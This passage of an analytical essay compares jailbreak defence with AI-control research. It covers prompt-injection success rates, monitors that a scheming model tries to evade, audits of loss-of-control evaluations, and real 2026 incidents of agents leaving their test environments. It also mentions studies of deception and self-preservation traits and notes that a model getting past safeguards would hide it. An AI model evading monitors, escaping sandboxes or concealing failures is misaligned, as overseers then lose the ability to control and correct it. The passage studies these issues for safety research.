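The series covers one company and one kind of misuse, and it may be unusually successful. For the industry as a whole, Bengio and colleagues plot developer-reported success rates for prompt injection within ten attempts against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over time but stayed relatively high. Each point is a different model, so the plot doesn't show the gain per iteration. Bengio and colleagues also judge that progress on worst-case robustness (resistance to the strongest attacks) has been slow.

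### What the reviews show about control

According to reviews and agendas from 2024 to 2026, control researchers have some of the records needed for this comparison. They have shared settings such as ControlArena, software that scores both the honest work and the attack, and a few exercises in which outside experts spent a known amount of time attacking a company's monitoring.

AISI's agenda doesn't report a series of scores for successive versions of a safeguard, tested in one setting against one attacker at a fixed level of usefulness. Neither does the control chapter of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 contributors helped to write. That chapter describes monitors as highly useful but imperfect, and lists reliable monitoring of a model that is trying to evade it as a problem for further research. Published timings are also missing,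 as *Timing one iteration and counting its cost* explains.

The two documents seem to disagree about how much control companies already use. AISI's agenda, from about 2025, describes the measures at leading developers as minimal. The *Consensus*, published in July 2026, describes monitoring and intervention as nearly universal, though their rigour varies. Companies may have added safeguards in the meantime, but the documents also count different things. The *Consensus* includes ordinary content filters, while AISI counts only measures designed for a model that tries to get around them.

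*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an audit of 102 evaluations of whether agents exceed their limits or stop safely, suggests that the problem goes beyond the reviews. Only 23 of the evaluations distinguish attempts that a safeguard blocked from those that took effect, and only 11 of those do so with a scored record. A safety score can't be calculated without that distinction. The evaluations also rarely report how much opportunity the agent had to do harm, and their rates can't be compared directly because some count by tool call, others by turn or minute. Many of them test how agents behave rather than how well a safeguard works, so their designers had less reason to count blocked attempts. The audit also relies on partial or second-hand reading for 29 evaluations and on abstracts for six.

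The control side of this comparison relies on reviews and agendas instead of the papers that report the experiments, which is a serious limitation. Reviews summarise results and often leave out the intermediate versions of a safeguard, and agendas mostly cover what remains to be done. Some control papers may well test several versions against the same attacker, and a reader could calculate a gain from those results. The gain per iteration in control is therefore unknown, and its absence from the reviews does not show that it is small.

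### The two fields side by side

| | Jailbreak defence | Control research |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of automatic scoring | Fast for single answers, though judging models make mistakes | Very fast for short programs, slow for agents that work for hours |
| Outside attackers | Bounty hunters, the public and government experts | A few expert exercises lasting about three weeks |
| Real traffic | Refusals measured on live conversations | No comparable false-alarm figures in the reviews |
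| Known real failures | Many successful jailbreaks | No confirmed schemer, but some real escapes from test environments |
| Stable yardstick | Partial: questions, rewards and guarded models changed | Shared settings exist, but tasks and attackers are still changing |
| Published successive rounds | Four systems with attempts, failures, cost and refusals | None in the reviews |

#### Attackers and real traffic

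Jailbreak defence has more outside attackers than control does, mainly because chatbots are public. Anyone with an account can try to break one, and companies can pay for the best results. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from the public. In control, the attacker is a model working inside the developer's systems. An outsider testing these safeguards needs access to sensitive code and infrastructure, which someone at the company has to arrange and supervise.

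Public products also explain some of the difference in traffic. Refusals annoy customers and classifiers cost money on every conversation, so a company has commercial reasons to measure both. A false alarm about an internal agent wastes an employee's time, but no customer sees it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts in intelligence, security and AI, says that safety work still concentrates on laboratory tests before release. It also points out that the cloud providers and other suppliers who could see traces of a loss of control aren't watching for one.

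Control researchers could close part of this gap without waiting for attacks. A developer whose agents routinely write code can run a monitor on that work and count how often the monitor flags honest changes. This would measure false alarms on real tasks, although the safety score would still have to come from tests.

#### Failures that people can count

A bounty hunter who breaks a classifier reports it to collect the reward, whereas a model that got past its safeguards would have every reason to hide it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) warns that in the most severe cases nobody may be able to detect the incident or identify its cause. Counting known failures in ordinary use could therefore make a poor safeguard look effective.

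Uuk and colleagues also reviewed 19 experimental studies of traits that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of them rated how well each study measured the trait, how much of the trait it covered and whether the result was likely to hold in real use. No study got the top rating for real use. For the most dangerous traits, they think responsible researchers may never be able to produce evidence that earns that rating, because a fully realistic test could cause the harm it was meant to study.

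Their review covers models available up to mid-2025 and examines whether models have these traits, not whether safeguards stop them. It still helps explain why control lacks a set of real cases. Jailbreak defenders can check a test against a model they know people have broken, but control researchers have to create a stand-in, and Kaur notes that its validity is an assumption.

The 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments are a partial exception. They are real failures of isolation, whatever the agents were trying to do, and researchers can test whether a new version would have prevented them. The incidents are less useful for estimating a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many other runs gave agents the same opportunity.

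#### Yardsticks and publication

A question about making a chemical weapon can stay in a test for years because its answer is just as dangerous when models improve. A control setting becomes outdated sooner because researchers have to replace its tasks once a weaker, trusted model can do them.

Control is also at an earlier stage. AISI plans to add settings and tasks to ControlArena, develop more realistic attackers and study human reviewers. These changes should all improve the tests, but each will make new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. A team could avoid this by keeping a few old safeguards and retesting them whenever the setting changes.

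Publication depends partly on each company's choices. Bengio and colleagues find that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic could present its classifiers as a product feature. Companies may see less benefit in publishing the weaknesses of their internal monitoring and might worry that future models will learn from the details.

### Where control may have the advantage

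Control researchers can instruct a model to attack thousands of times overnight, and they can do this years before any model tries to sabotage its developer on its own. Jailbreak defenders also use automated attackers, but so far they have relied heavily on people to find new weaknesses.

The inner loop may also be faster in control than in jailbreak defense. A researcher can change a monitor's instructions in minutes, while a new jailbreak classifier usually needs fresh examples, training and a new threshold. The difference may be small in practice, because jailbreak defenders can also change instructions or replay thousands of stored attacks. Researchers in both fields have yet to publish the timings needed to compare them.

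A faster loop can make up for smaller gains per iteration. Suppose each iteration divides a safeguard's failure rate by 1.05. After 20 iterations, a rate of 10% would fall to about 3.8%, a 2.7-fold reduction. (These numbers are invented and are not estimates of the actual gain in control.) But confirming a single step, from 10% to about 9.5%, would take roughly 61,000 unpaired runs per version at 80% power, while comparing the first version with the last would take about 255 runs per version.

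A team with a fast loop and small gains therefore can't check each step. It has to keep changes that look promising, accept that some are useless, and test the accumulated result against the original on fresh attacks. Readers can calculate the total gain from that final comparison, but they can calculate the gain per iteration only if the team also reports how many versions it tried.
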